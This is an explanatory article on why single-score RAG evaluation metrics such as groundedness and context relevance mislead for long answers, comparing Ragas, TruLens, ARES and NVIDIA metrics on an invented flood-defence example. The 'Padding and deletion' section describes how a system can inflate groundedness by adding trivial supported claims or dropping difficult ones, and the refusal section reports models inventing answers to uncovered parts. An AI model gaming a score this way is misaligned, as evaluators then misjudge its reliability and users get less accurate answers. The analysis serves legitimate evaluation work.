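# Why single-score metrics such as context relevance and groundedness fall short for long retrieval-augmented answers

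## What does evaluating a retrieval-augmented answer involve?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step fetches documents and a language model uses them to answer a question. Organisations use RAG so that a chatbot can draw on internal files, recent news or specialist literature that the model's training data did not contain. RAG makes invented statements less common but does not eliminate them. The search can return the wrong documents, and the model can misread the right ones or add material that none of them contains.

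Anyone who runs such a system therefore has to grade its answers, usually with two or three numbers. The main ones are context relevance, which is how far the retrieved text bears on the question, and groundedness (some frameworks call it "faithfulness"), which is how far the retrieved text supports the answer. In *RAGCHECKER*, a framework for tracing errors in RAG systems to their causes, Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024) argue that the common measures work well for concise answers but miss finer distinctions in long ones.

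### From question to answer

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the technique in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, and their design still shows its main parts. They split the articles in a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million 100-word passages, which practitioners now call chunks. A program called the retriever turned each chunk and each incoming question into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then returned the chunks whose numbers were closest to the question's. During training, it returned the top five or ten. The generator, a language model, then received the question and the retrieved chunks and wrote the answer.

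Newer systems add steps around this core. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Gan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that rewrite the question before the search, query a live search engine, or reorder the results before the model receives them. In each case, the retrieved context is all the chunks that reach the model for one question.

The retrieved context usually includes some irrelevant text. A retriever that must return six chunks will do so even if only four are useful, and a useful chunk often contains irrelevant sentences too. The generator can also draw on what it retains from training. On one standard test, Lewis and colleagues' system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved document contained the answer. So a statement can be true without any support in the context, and it can be false despite full support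 if the document is wrong or out of date.

### What a grader can compare

A finished run leaves three texts: the question, the retrieved context and the answer. They form three pairs, and a grader can examine each.

- Question and context: did the search bring back text that bears on the question?
- Context and answer: does the retrieved text support what the answer says?
- Answer and question: does the answer address what the user asked?

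*The RAG Triad*, a page from the makers of the TruLens evaluation library, treats these as the three edges of the pipeline, and Gan and colleagues list the same pairs in their survey. Each can fail while the others hold. For example, an answer may follow its context faithfully when the context describes the wrong town, or address every part of the question with invented facts.

None of the three comparisons requires a known right answer. This reference-free grading is practical because people who build RAG systems usually have no answers from human annotators to compare against, according to *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023), an early framework for grading such systems automatically. *Deepchecks* (2026), a paper about a commercial evaluation product, adds that such answers are often expensive to obtain.

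The alternative is to compare the system's answer with a reference answer that people accept as correct and complete. This comparison exposes two faults that reference-free grading tends to miss. The first is a false statement that the system copied accurately from a bad document. The second is a partial omission. A grader with only the question may detect that an answer ignores the cost altogether, but cannot detect that it names only one of two funders. Microsoft's *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) evaluators (classic)*, a page of developer documentation, likewise describes groundedness and relevance checks that run without a reference and a completeness check that needs one.

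People can do this grading by hand, but it is slow and expensive. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid about $4 to have one short biography checked for *FActScore*, a study of factual errors in machine-written biographies. Most frameworks therefore use a judge model, a language model prompted or trained to grade another system's output. The prompt sets out the criteria and the form of the verdict, which may be a number, a label or a choice between two answers. A judge model can be wrong, and its verdict on the same text can change between runs.

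### Claims, entailment, precision and recall

A claim is a single statement in an answer that a grader can check on its own. Min and colleagues use "atomic fact" for much the same thing, a short sentence that conveys one piece of information. The sentence "The wall, which opened in May, cost £14 million" contains two claims, and either could be wrong while the other is right.

A grader checks a claim by asking whether another text entails it, meaning that if the text is true, the claim must be too. For example, "The wall cost £14 million, £2 million over budget" entails "The wall went over budget", but not the reverse. In practice, graders apply a looser standard than strict logic and ask whether a reasonable reader of the passage would think the claim very probably true. A passage may also contradict the claim or leave it open. Many graders label both outcomes "not supported", even though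 inventing a detail is a different error from contradicting the passage.

Once the grader has a verdict for each claim, two ratios follow, both borrowed from the study of search engines:

precision = correct claims in the answer ÷ all claims in the answer

recall = reference claims that the answer contains ÷ all claims in the reference answer

Precision falls when an answer makes wrong claims, and recall falls when it leaves things out. A system can raise its precision by saying less. An answer with one correct claim has perfect precision but very poor recall if the reference contains ten claims. Evaluators who want one figure for both often use the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two (twice their product divided by their sum), which is low if either is low. For the search step, precision is the share of fetched material that is useful, and recall is the share of needed material that the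 search fetched.

Microsoft usefully describes groundedness as the precision side of an answer and completeness as the recall side. However, groundedness measures precision against the retrieved context, not against the truth, so a false claim from a faulty chunk counts in the answer's favour.

### Two kinds of single score

Two quite different procedures can produce "a groundedness of 0.8", and people often discuss the results as if they were the same thing.

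A holistic score is one rating that a judge model gives to a whole answer or a whole context, using a description of the quality being rated. For example, Microsoft's groundedness evaluator returns a whole number from 1 to 5 with a short written reason, and by default it passes anything that scores 3 or more. An aggregate score is one number that a program computes from many smaller verdicts, usually as their average. The main groundedness measure in *Ragas* is an aggregate score based on a separate verdict for each statement in the answer.

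A holistic score comes with at most a sentence or two of explanation, so nobody can tell how much the judge deducted for a wrong date, or whether it noticed the error at all. Es and colleagues also note that such ratings are sensitive to the wording of the prompt. An aggregate score is calculated from a list of verdicts on individual claims, but averaging discards those details. Averaging also usually treats all claims as equally important, which Min and colleagues explicitly state as an assumption of their measure. A score based on the claims in an answer also doesn't account for claims the answer never made.

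Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compares judging an answer claim by claim with judging it as a whole. Four judge models were given a question and a reference answer, and labelled a candidate answer as supported, partially supported or unsupported. They either split the candidate into claims and checked each against the reference, or applied a rubric to the whole answer. One test used ASQA, a collection of ambiguous questions whose full answers have several parts, and Zhang made incomplete candidates by keeping only half of the parts. On this test, the whole-answer rubric was more accurate with every judge, by 7 to 16 percentage points. When working claim by claim, two of the judges verified the claims that were present and passed most of the incomplete answers, recognising only 16% and 12.5% of them as partially supported.

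On TruthfulQA, where the bad candidates repeat popular misconceptions, the order reversed. Checking claim by claim was at least as accurate as the rubric for all four judges, and clearly better for two. The comparison was slightly uneven because the rubric mentioned completeness and the main claim-splitting prompt did not. But Zhang also tried other wordings on a small sample of ASQA, including a claim-splitting prompt that asked for completeness, and the rubric stayed ahead. The two procedures seem to fail in different places, with omissions the weak point of checking an answer's own claims, so critics of "single scores" need to specify which kind they mean.

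### Why long answers are harder to grade

Questions have been getting longer. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of shared tests backed by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has a track for RAG systems. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) explain in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* that the organisers replaced short keyword-style queries in 2025 with requests several sentences long, with answers of up to 400 words. Their sample request is about the effect of sport on society. The organisers divided it into nine sub-topics, including athletes' pay, inclusion, advances in equipment and the role of mindset. A passage on equipment may be directly relevant to one sub-topic and irrelevant to the other eight.

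In the 2026 round, the 119 requests averaged 83 words and the typical request contained two question marks, according to *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026), a report by one of the competing teams. The limit on answers rose to 1,024 words. The team's answers averaged 996 words in about 67 units, and roughly a quarter of the units had no citation.

Long answers also mix good and bad material, often within a single sentence. The biographies that Min and colleagues collected from ChatGPT in 2023 each contained about 155 words and 35 facts. Some 40% of the sentences combined supported and unsupported information, so a yes-or-no verdict would misdescribe those sentences, let alone the whole text. Errors were more frequent towards the end of a biography than at the start, so tests with short answers would have missed many of them.

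Models have since improved considerably. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) measured what share of the claims in answers to clinical questions were supported by the reference sections the model had read. The best models exceeded 92.5%, and Claude Opus 5 reached 85.1%. Even at 92.5%, a long answer with forty claims would contain three unsupported ones, and the percentage doesn't show whether those three concern a drug dose or a passing remark.

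An answer can leave out claims it should include, as well as make supported and unsupported ones. Ru and colleagues build their framework around this mixture of correct, incorrect and missing claims.

### A running example

All the later calculations use the following invented example. A resident asks a RAG system how much the town's new flood defences cost, who paid for them, when the work finished, and how the defences performed in a flood the following winter. The table gives the counts for the reference answer, the retrieved context and the system's answer.

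| Item | Count |
|---|---|
| **Reference answer: all claims** | **10** |
| On cost | 3 |
| On funders | 2 |
| On the completion date | 2 |
| On performance in the later flood | 3 |
| **Retrieved context: all chunks** | **6** |
| Chunks that contain reference claims | 4 |
| Chunks about another town | 2 |
| Sentences in the six chunks | 40 |
| Sentences useful for the question | 8 |
| Reference claims that the chunks support (none on performance) | 7 |
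| **System's answer: all claims** | **12** |
| Correct, and in the chunks | 6 |
| Correct, but in no chunk (a minor point on performance) | 1 |
| Wrong, from useful chunks | 2 |
| Wrong, from a chunk about the other town | 1 |
| Wrong, and in no chunk | 2 |

A claim is correct here if the reference answer entails it. Each of the seven correct claims matches a different claim in the reference, and the answer lacks the other three reference claims. Two of those concern performance in the flood, a topic on which the search found nothing. The third is the name of the main funder, which the system left out even though it was in the retrieved chunks.

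The five wrong claims have different origins. Two repeat out-of-date statements that appear next to correct ones in useful chunks. One comes from a chunk about the other town. That chunk was taken from the middle of a longer document and refers only to "the town", so a grader who compares the claim with the chunk's wording will find support for it. The model made up the remaining two, which describe how the defences held up in the flood.

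## How do common frameworks score relevance and groundedness?

The same answer about flood defences can score 0.75 or 0.5 for groundedness, or simply fail, depending on the framework. The frameworks mostly agree on what to compare, but they differ in how much text the judge model sees at once, what form its verdict takes and how a program turns the verdicts into a number.

### Counting statements and sentences

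In Ragas, Es and colleagues compute groundedness in two steps. The judge first receives the question and the answer, with an instruction to write one or more short statements from each sentence. It then receives the retrieved context and the list of statements, and decides whether the context supports each one, with a brief explanation before every yes or no. The score is a ratio:

groundedness = statements that the context supports ÷ all statements in the answer

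In the running example, the answer makes 12 claims. The chunks support nine of them: the six correct ones, the two out-of-date ones and the one about the other town. The score is therefore 9/12 = 0.75.

Ragas still scores faithfulness as the share of an answer's statements that the context supports. The *Faithfulness* page of its current documentation gives the example of an answer stating that Einstein was born in Germany on 20 March 1879, when the context gives 14 March. The context supports one of the two statements, so the answer scores 0.5. Developers can replace the LLM judge that checks the statements with a small, free classifier from the company Vectara.

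For context relevance, the judge copies verbatim the sentences that could help answer the question. If it finds none, it returns "Insufficient Information".

context relevance = extracted sentences ÷ all sentences in the retrieved context

In the running example, eight of the 40 sentences are useful, so the ratio is 8/40 = 0.20. Es and colleagues designed the ratio to penalise padding because long contexts cost more to process and language models often make poor use of information in the middle of a long text.

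Answer relevance works backwards. The judge reads the answer alone and writes questions that it would answer. An embedding model turns these questions and the user's own into lists of numbers, as a retriever does with chunks. A program then calculates the cosine similarity of each pair, a measure of how closely the two lists point in the same direction, and takes the average:

answer relevance = (1/n) × Σ sim(q, qᵢ)

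Here q is the user's question, qᵢ is one of the generated questions and n is the number of generated questions, which is three by default, according to Ragas' *Response Relevancy*. *Response Relevancy* gives the example of a user who asks where France is and what its capital is. If the answer says only that France is in western Europe, all the generated questions will be about location, and the similarity drops. The score doesn't measure accuracy, so an answer that named the wrong capital could still score well.

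The score is hard to interpret on its own. In the page's sample code, the question is when the first Super Bowl took place and the answer gives the date directly, yet it scores only 0.917. A developer who sees 0.85 can't tell whether the answer missed something or the generated questions used different words. Long answers probably make this worse. The resident in the running example asked about four topics, and if each generated question covers only one of them, even a complete answer will get a lower score.

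### Rating each piece from 0 to 3

TruLens handles most of these steps differently. Its designers introduced the name "RAG Triad" in 2023 for context relevance, groundedness and answer relevance together. They claim that satisfactory scores on all three show that an application is "hallucination free", at least to the extent that the documents it searches are accurate.

The designers, now at the data company Snowflake, published their prompts in Snowflake's *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for the RAG Triad Metrics* (2025). For context relevance, the judge sees the question and one chunk at a time, and rates the chunk on a four-point scale:

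- 0: no relevance to the question
- 1: slightly related information, not enough to answer it
- 2: some relevant information, still not enough to answer it
- 3: information that can answer it

The prompt includes an instruction to be "critical and strict", which the designers added to prevent inflated ratings. The program converts each rating to a number between 0 and 1.

Six chunks produce six scores, which must be combined. TruLens' *Feedback Aggregation* lists `numpy.mean`, an ordinary average, as the default. The current TruLens quickstart also sets the average explicitly, with a comment that developers can choose another method. They could, for example, use the lowest score if one bad chunk is enough to harm the answer.

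In the running example, no single chunk answers all four parts of the resident's question, so a strict judge would not give any of them a 3. Suppose it gives 2 to each of the four useful chunks and 0 to the two about the other town. Context relevance is then (4 × 2 + 2 × 0) ÷ (6 × 3) = 0.44. This is more than double the Ragas score for the same search, because the judge rates each useful chunk as a whole, however many irrelevant sentences it contains.

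To score groundedness, TruLens first splits the answer. Snowflake describes doing this either with a program that finds sentence boundaries or with a language model that picks out claims. If a sentence contains more than one claim, splitting by sentence means the judge gives them all a single rating.

A language model then removes trivial items. In an example from the TruLens reference documentation, a four-sentence answer about the University of Washington begins "Hi. I'm here to help." The filter removes those two sentences. If one of the remaining sentences gets the top rating and the other gets 0, the average is 0.5.

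The judge compares each remaining claim with all the retrieved chunks together. It must describe the supporting evidence before rating the claim from 0 to 3. If it gives 3 to the nine supported claims in the running example and 0 to the other three, the average is 0.75 when scaled to a 0-to-1 range, the same as in Ragas. But the scale also allows partial credit. The judge's instructions are to consider indirect evidence but not to mistake it for direct support, so a loosely supported claim might get a 1 or a 2.

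By default, a refusal such as "I don't know" gets 0 for answer relevance but full marks for groundedness, because it makes no claims that the context could fail to support. A system that refused every question would therefore have perfect groundedness. TruLens offers a variant, used in the quickstart, in which the judge also considers whether the question could have been answered from the context, and marks down needless refusals.

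TruLens gives answer relevance a holistic score from 0 to 3. An answer must address every part of the question to score 3. The judge is also instructed to give 0 to an answer that is "confidently FALSE", but Snowflake acknowledges that a wrong answer can still score as perfectly relevant. The judge has no reference answer, so it can only penalise errors it recognises.

### Training judges and correcting their average

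Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues (2023) objected that hand-written prompts adapt poorly to new document collections and don't guarantee quality. Their framework, ARES, instead trains a set of judges for each collection.

ARES first uses a language model to write questions and answers about passages from the collection. It discards any question for which a search does not return the original passage as the top result. It then creates bad examples. Some pair a question with an unrelated passage, or with a different passage from the same document, which is harder to spot. Others pair a question with an answer to a different question, or with one that the model wrote to contradict the passage. ARES uses the good and bad examples to train three small classifiers, one each for context relevance, groundedness and answer relevance.

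Each classifier outputs yes or no. For groundedness, "yes" means the answer is faithful to the retrieved passage and adds nothing beyond it. The flood-defence answer has three unsupported claims, so the output should be "no", as it should for an answer with one unsupported claim out of twelve. ARES then reports the share of a system's answers that pass, so this score describes the system across many questions.

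Trained judges make mistakes too, and ARES corrects for them with a statistical method called prediction-powered inference. People label a small set of examples, and the program measures how far the judge's pass rate differs from theirs. In its simplest form, the correction is:

corrected pass rate = judge's pass rate on unlabelled answers + (people's pass rate − judge's pass rate on labelled answers)

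Suppose a judge passes 80% of several thousand unlabelled answers. On 200 labelled answers it passes 78%, while people pass 72%. The judge's pass rate is six percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate is 74%. The method also gives a confidence interval, a range that reflects the uncertainty in both sets of verdicts. The method corrects only the average, not wrong verdicts on individual answers.

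Saad-Falcon and colleagues tried between 25 and 400 human labels and found that they needed at least about 150. Labels from GPT-4 worked less well than human ones. In fields such as law or medicine, labelers may need specialist knowledge, which makes even 150 labels expensive.

### Two quick ratings of the whole

Ragas also offers a set of holistic metrics from NVIDIA. Ragas' *Nvidia Metrics* explains that the judge gives a rating of 0, 1 or 2 for each of two differently worded prompts. For groundedness, 0 means that the context does not support the answer at all, 1 means partial support, and 2 means that every statement appears in the context or follows from it. The program halves each rating and averages the two, or uses just one if the other is unusable.

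The flood-defence answer has nine supported claims and three unsupported ones, so both prompts should lead to "partially grounded", for a score of (0.5 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.5. Context relevance is scored the same way, with one rating for all the chunks together. The chunks cover three of the resident's four topics and include material on another town, so both prompts should lead to "partially relevant", which again gives 0.5.

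Only five scores are possible:

| Ratings from the two prompts | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.25 |
| 1 and 1, or 0 and 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.75 |
| 2 and 2 | 1 |

By contrast, a ratio for a 12-claim answer can take 13 values, from 0/12 to 12/12. A judge that follows the two-prompt scale exactly will give 0.5 to every such answer with 1 to 11 supported claims, so a developer could fix five unsupported claims and see no change in the score. Scores of 0.25 and 0.75 arise only when the two prompts produce different ratings, so they reflect the judge's inconsistency as much as the answer. A score of 0.5 can also come from complete disagreement, with one rating of 0 and one of 2.

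Ragas adopted this method for context relevance in place of its original sentence ratio. The documentation describes the new method as more efficient, less prone to errors over where sentences begin and end, and more robust, but reports no test of its robustness. For groundedness, both the two-prompt score and the older claim-based score need two calls to a judge model, but the older one uses more text because it breaks the answer into claims and gives reasons for each verdict. The two-prompt score doesn't provide that detail. The documentation describes its result simply as a raw score, and says that context relevance "provides a raw score without explanations".

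The four designs produce quite different results for the running example:

| Framework | Context relevance | Groundedness |
|---|---|---|
| Ragas (2023) | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| TruLens, with the ratings assumed above | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| ARES, if its judges are right | Yes for four chunks, no for two | No |
| NVIDIA metrics in Ragas | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A target such as "context relevance above 0.4" therefore means little unless it names the framework.

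### The designers' own tests

Es and colleagues tested Ragas on WikiEval, a small dataset built from 50 Wikipedia pages about events since the start of 2022. ChatGPT wrote a question about each page's introduction and answered it from that text. For each measure, the team then created a worse answer or context to compare with the original. For groundedness, ChatGPT answered without seeing the page. For answer relevance, the team told it to answer incompletely. For context relevance, they padded the introduction with related sentences, mostly from pages that linked to the original page. Two people chose the better version in each pair and agreed in 90% to 95% of cases.

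The table shows how often each automatic method made the same choice as the people. Random guessing would score about 0.50.

| Method | Groundedness | Answer relevance | Context relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ragas | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| ChatGPT rates each version from 0 to 10 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| ChatGPT picks the better version | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.52 |

This is good evidence that splitting an answer into statements helped the judge used at the time, gpt-3.5-turbo-16k. The groundedness test was easy, though. In the published example, the unfaithful answer says that James Cameron directed *Oppenheimer* and Tom Cruise played the lead, which is much easier to spot than three unsupported claims among twelve. Context relevance was the hardest quality to measure. Es and colleagues observed that ChatGPT often struggled to select the crucial sentences, especially from the longer contexts that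 long answers usually need.

Snowflake tested the TruLens judges with GPT-4o after using evaluation results to improve the prompts. A judge's precision falls when it accepts too much, and its recall falls when it rejects too much.

| Measure | Test data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | LLM-AggreFact | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Context relevance | TREC-DL | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
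| Answer relevance | HotpotQA | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.79 |

Snowflake tested the TruLens judge on 11,000 held-out examples from LLM-AggreFact, which combines 11 collections of claims that annotators have marked as supported or unsupported. The judge performed about as well as Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a model trained specifically for this task. Its F1 was slightly higher than the specialist model's 0.78, while its Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was slightly lower, at 0.54 compared with 0.55.

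A precision of 0.78 means that 22% of the claims the judge passed were unsupported according to the labels. An answer can therefore receive a perfect groundedness score and still contain unsupported claims, which seriously weakens the promise of a "hallucination free" application.

The context relevance judge was even more lenient. The test used passages from a TREC search task that people had graded from 0 to 3, with 2 and 3 counting as relevant. Nearly half of the passages that the judge called relevant had been graded 0 or 1. UMBRELA, another prompt for judging relevance, had a better precision of 0.60 but a recall of only 0.64. Snowflake accepts lower precision in return for higher recall because the result is a higher F1. But the lenient judge is the worse choice for a developer who wants to know how much irrelevant text the search returns.

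The answer relevance test was the easiest of the three because Snowflake made the negative examples by attaching answers to the wrong questions. The judge almost never accepted these mismatched answers, but it also rejected about a third of the genuine ones.

ARES is meant to rank systems, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested it differently. They built nine mock systems for each of six datasets, with known success rates from 70% to 90% in steps of 2.5 points. They measured each ranking with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when every pair of systems is in the right order. For context relevance, ARES scored between 0.83 and 1.0 and Ragas between 0.72 and 0.94.

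The gap was far wider on accuracy, where ARES reached 68% to 92% on context relevance, depending on the dataset, and Ragas only 15% to 36%. So the original Ragas metric usually ranked systems in nearly the right order, but its scores were a poor guide to how often their searches succeeded. That could be enough for a team that only needs to know which of two search settings works better.

The team also ranked real systems successfully, but each system retrieved a single passage, and an answer counted as correct if it contained the expected short answer. Neither condition matches the case of a long answer drawn from many chunks.

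Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested ARES's groundedness estimates on two sets of machine-written text with human labels. In the first, from dialogues about Wikipedia topics, 45.8% of the answers were faithful and ARES estimated 47.8%. In the second, from news articles, the true figure was 85.9% and the estimate was 83.5%. The judge was much less reliable on individual answers. It was right 62.5% of the time on the dialogues and 84.0% on the news, where labelling every answer faithful would have been right 85.9% of the time. ARES can therefore estimate how often a system is faithful even when it can't reliably identify the unfaithful answers.

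All of these results come from older models. The Ragas test used a version of GPT-3.5, the TruLens test used GPT-4o, and the ARES judges are small classifiers built on DeBERTa, a model from 2021. The TruLens quickstart now uses gpt-5-nano. Newer judges are probably more accurate, but the designers' figures don't measure the improvement. Better judges would not change the formulas either, and the two-prompt score would still have only five values.

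### Why these designs spread

Most of these scores need no reference answer, which is their main attraction. NVIDIA's *RAG Evaluation Metrics* lists the inputs for each Ragas metric in the company's evaluation service. Context relevance requires only the question and the retrieved chunks, while context recall, the recall of the search step, also requires a reference answer. A team can therefore measure relevance on real users' questions from the first day, but must write reference answers before measuring recall. ARES is a partial exception because it needs human labels, though a few hundred are enough to compare many systems.

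The scores also cost little compared with paying people to check the answer. Ragas needs two calls to a judge model to compute groundedness, however many claims the answer contains. TruLens needs more because it rates chunks and claims one at a time. The running example would take 18 ratings, plus the work of splitting and filtering the answer.

Large platforms have since made the metrics easy to adopt. Databricks lets developers call a Ragas metric by name, and AWS's *Use metrics to understand RAG system performance* lists context relevance among the built-in measures of Amazon Bedrock, its service for running AI models. Mistral AI recommends the RAG Triad to its customers as a popular framework. The Ragas groundedness formula also appears in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*.

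Because of this convenience, many developers use a score without looking at its formula, and the formula can change while the name stays the same. In Ragas, "context relevance" was a share of sentences in 2023 and is now an average of two ratings. A team that upgraded between the two versions could see the running example's score rise from 0.20 to 0.5 without changing its search.

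## What does one groundedness score hide in a long answer?

Ragas gives the flood-defence answer a groundedness score of 9/12 = 0.75, and so does TruLens if its judge awards no partial credit. A developer can work out that a quarter of the claims lack support, but not which ones. The three unsupported claims could be any of 220 combinations, all of which would produce the same score.

Here the three unsupported claims are all about how the defences performed in the flood, which the search found nothing about. Two are made up and the third happens to be true. A resident who knew this would look elsewhere for news of the flood. If the three claims had been spread across cost, funding and dates, the score would be the same, but the resident would need to respond differently.

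In an aggregate score, this loss of location is the easiest to repair, because the program judges every claim before averaging the verdicts. The groundedness prompt in *WinSyn* (2026), an automated pipeline for testing companies' question-answering systems, instructs the judge to return each claim with a verdict, a reason and the label of the supporting chunk. A developer who saves that list can find the three claims in seconds, but a holistic score comes with no such list.

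### One serious error among many claims

Suppose a medical answer makes 20 claims and the context supports all except an invented drug dose. Its groundedness is 19/20 = 0.95. Another 20-claim answer whose only unsupported claim is the year a clinic opened also scores 0.95.

In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) measured how little a crucial error changes an average score. They had a language model write long answers to 6,733 questions, then make two altered copies of each answer, one with the most important fact falsified and one with it left out. For a question about Geronimo's tribe, the false copy changed only "Apache" to "Sioux".

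FActScore measures the share of an answer's claims that a trusted source supports. Falsifying the key fact in an answer lowered its score by only about 5–7%. The original answers contained 22 claims on average for questions with a single answer and 29 for open-ended ones, so one wrong claim should lower the score by roughly 3–5%. The measured drop is slightly larger, possibly because a false fact can affect more than one claim.

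Grading against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, can do even worse. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) inserted single clinical errors into medical answers and graded the original and altered versions against the same rubric. In one pair, the two scores were indistinguishable even though the altered answer gave a dose a hundred times too high. Twelve clinical reviewers looked at a sample of 117 pairs, and in 80.3% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or the treatment.

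The cause is different, though, because a claim-based average includes the dose as one claim in twenty, while under a rubric the dose goes unchecked if no criterion covers it.

### What length does to an average

Suppose each claim independently has a 95% chance of support. The expected groundedness is then 0.95 for an answer of any length, but the chance that the whole answer has support is 0.95 multiplied by itself once for every claim:

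chance that all n claims have support = 0.95ⁿ

| Claims in the answer | Expected groundedness | Expected unsupported claims | Chance that every claim has support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 77% |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 20 | 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 40 | 0.95 | 2 | 13% |
| 67 | 0.95 | 3.4 | 3% |

The answers that Irankhah and colleagues submitted to TREC in 2026 averaged 67 units, which matches the last row if each unit makes one claim. For a 40-claim answer to have a 90% chance of being fully supported, each claim would need a 99.7% chance of being supported.

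A fixed groundedness threshold allows more unsupported claims in a long answer than in a short one. With a threshold of 0.9, a five-claim answer with one unsupported claim scores 0.8 and fails, while a 40-claim answer with four unsupported claims scores 0.9 and passes.

Real errors are not independent. In the flood-defence answer, one gap in the search led to all three unsupported claims. When errors cluster like this, more answers are fully supported than the formula predicts. In the extreme case, where the claims in an answer are either all supported or all unsupported, the chance of full support stays at 95% however long the answer is.

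The 95% may not stay constant either. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reviews several studies that found more errors in later text or lower precision in longer outputs, and one that found that longer descriptions did not contain more hallucinations. The true chance for a 40-claim answer could therefore be well above or below 13%, so the table is best read as an illustration of how far the two measures can differ.

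### Padding and deletion

A system can raise its groundedness score without correcting any unsupported claims. If it added eight trivial claims that the chunks support, such as "the town has flood defences", to the flood-defence answer, the score would rise from 9/12 = 0.75 to 17/20 = 0.85. With 48 such claims it would reach 57/60 = 0.95, even though the answer would still contain the same three unsupported claims.

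*WinSyn* tells its judge to mark common knowledge and trivially true statements as supported, so padding can raise the score even when no chunk mentions it. TruLens instead filters out trivial claims before scoring, but Snowflake defines these as claims that "do not contain fact", which covers a greeting but probably not an obvious fact about the town.

Deleting claims can also raise the score. Without its three claims about the flood, the answer would score 9/9 = 1.0, but it would lose a correct statement and no longer answer one of the resident's four questions. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, likewise describes how a model can raise its share of supported statements by dropping difficult ones, while conveying less information.

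### Missing parts, and whether answer relevance finds them

Groundedness is the share of an answer's own claims that are supported, so omitting a fact doesn't lower the score. When Wanner and colleagues removed the key fact from their answers, the FActScore results stayed about the same. *Beyond Precision* (2026) therefore pairs the share of supported claims with a separate measure of recall.

In the RAG Triad, answer relevance is supposed to reflect missing parts. The TruLens judge reserves a 3 for answers that address the whole question, so an answer that covers one, two or three parts of a four-part question can only get a 1 or a 2. A developer who sees a 2 can't tell how many parts are missing, or which ones.

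Deleting everything about the flood, as described above, would raise groundedness to 1.0 but should still lower the answer relevance rating, perhaps from 3 to 2. A developer who watched both scores would notice that one rose as the other fell.

Partial omissions are harder to detect. The original flood-defence answer touches on all four topics, so a judge that followed the instructions would probably give it a 3. But the answer leaves out the main funder and two of the three reference claims about the flood, and it invents two others. The judge receives only the question and the answer, neither of which shows that another funder exists.

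There is also little evidence on how reliably judges rate partial answers. Snowflake's test included no partial answers. Es and colleagues tested incomplete answers, but their questions came from the introductions of Wikipedia pages, and a question with four separate parts is a harder test.

### Supported and true are different things

A claim can have support in the context and still be wrong. The flood-defence answer contains all four combinations:

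| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| In the chunks | 6 | 3 |
| Not in the chunks | 1 | 2 |

Groundedness is the share of claims in the top row (9/12 = 0.75), and correctness is the share in the left column (7/12 = 0.58). The three claims in the top right are the two out-of-date statements and the one about the other town.

Improving one measure can lower the other. If the developer stopped the model from adding the true but unsupported remark about the flood, groundedness would rise to 9/11 = 0.82 and correctness would fall to 6/11 = 0.55. This may still be the right choice for a bank or a hospital, where staff need to trace every statement to a document.

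*A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems* (Arora, Avaiya and colleagues, 2026) points out that in regulated fields a grounded answer can rest on a source that is stale, unauthorised or wrongly attributed. The paper's software library adds separate checks that don't need a judge model. One compares the retrieved documents with a dated snapshot of the collection and looks for any that a newer version has replaced. Others check access rights, citations and numbers.

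Many teams don't keep the records these checks need, and the checks would not catch every problem in the running example. The out-of-date statements appear alongside correct ones, so the document containing them may be current. The chunk about the other town may also be current.

Answer relevance is a poor check for false claims because its judge doesn't see the source. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested three judges with and without the source text on LLM-AggreFact, which Snowflake also used. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on faulty items and its accuracy on sound ones. Guessing would score 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it.

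### Refusals

When the retrieved context covers only part of a question, the model should say so, but models often don't unless told to. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) gave two models three-part questions with reference material that often covered only one or two of the parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim about 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 90%. Adding one sentence to the prompt, telling them to answer only from the material and to say when it fell short, cut these rates to 0% and 6%.

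Frameworks score such an admission differently. Suppose the flood-defence system replaced its three claims about the flood with "The documents do not say how the defences performed." The TruLens prompt gives an admission of ignorance full marks, so groundedness would be 10/10 = 1.0. Ragas checks for support in the context and may find none for a statement about what the context lacks, which would make the score 9/10 = 0.9.

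In Mohammadi's test, Ragas scored all twenty hand-labelled answers below 1, including the five that Mohammadi had judged free of unsupported claims. It counted "I don't have that information" as unsupported, along with advice and simple arithmetic on figures in the material. The test was small and had only one labeller, but it shows that an honest partial answer can lose marks.

The TruLens rule has the opposite weakness, because an admission of ignorance can be false. Kumar and colleagues describe a case from RAGTruth, a collection of RAG answers in which people have marked the errors. When asked the average cost of a second-storey extension, the system replied that it could not tell from the passages, although one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge given only the answer found nothing wrong in three separate runs, but flagged the answer when given the passages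 too.

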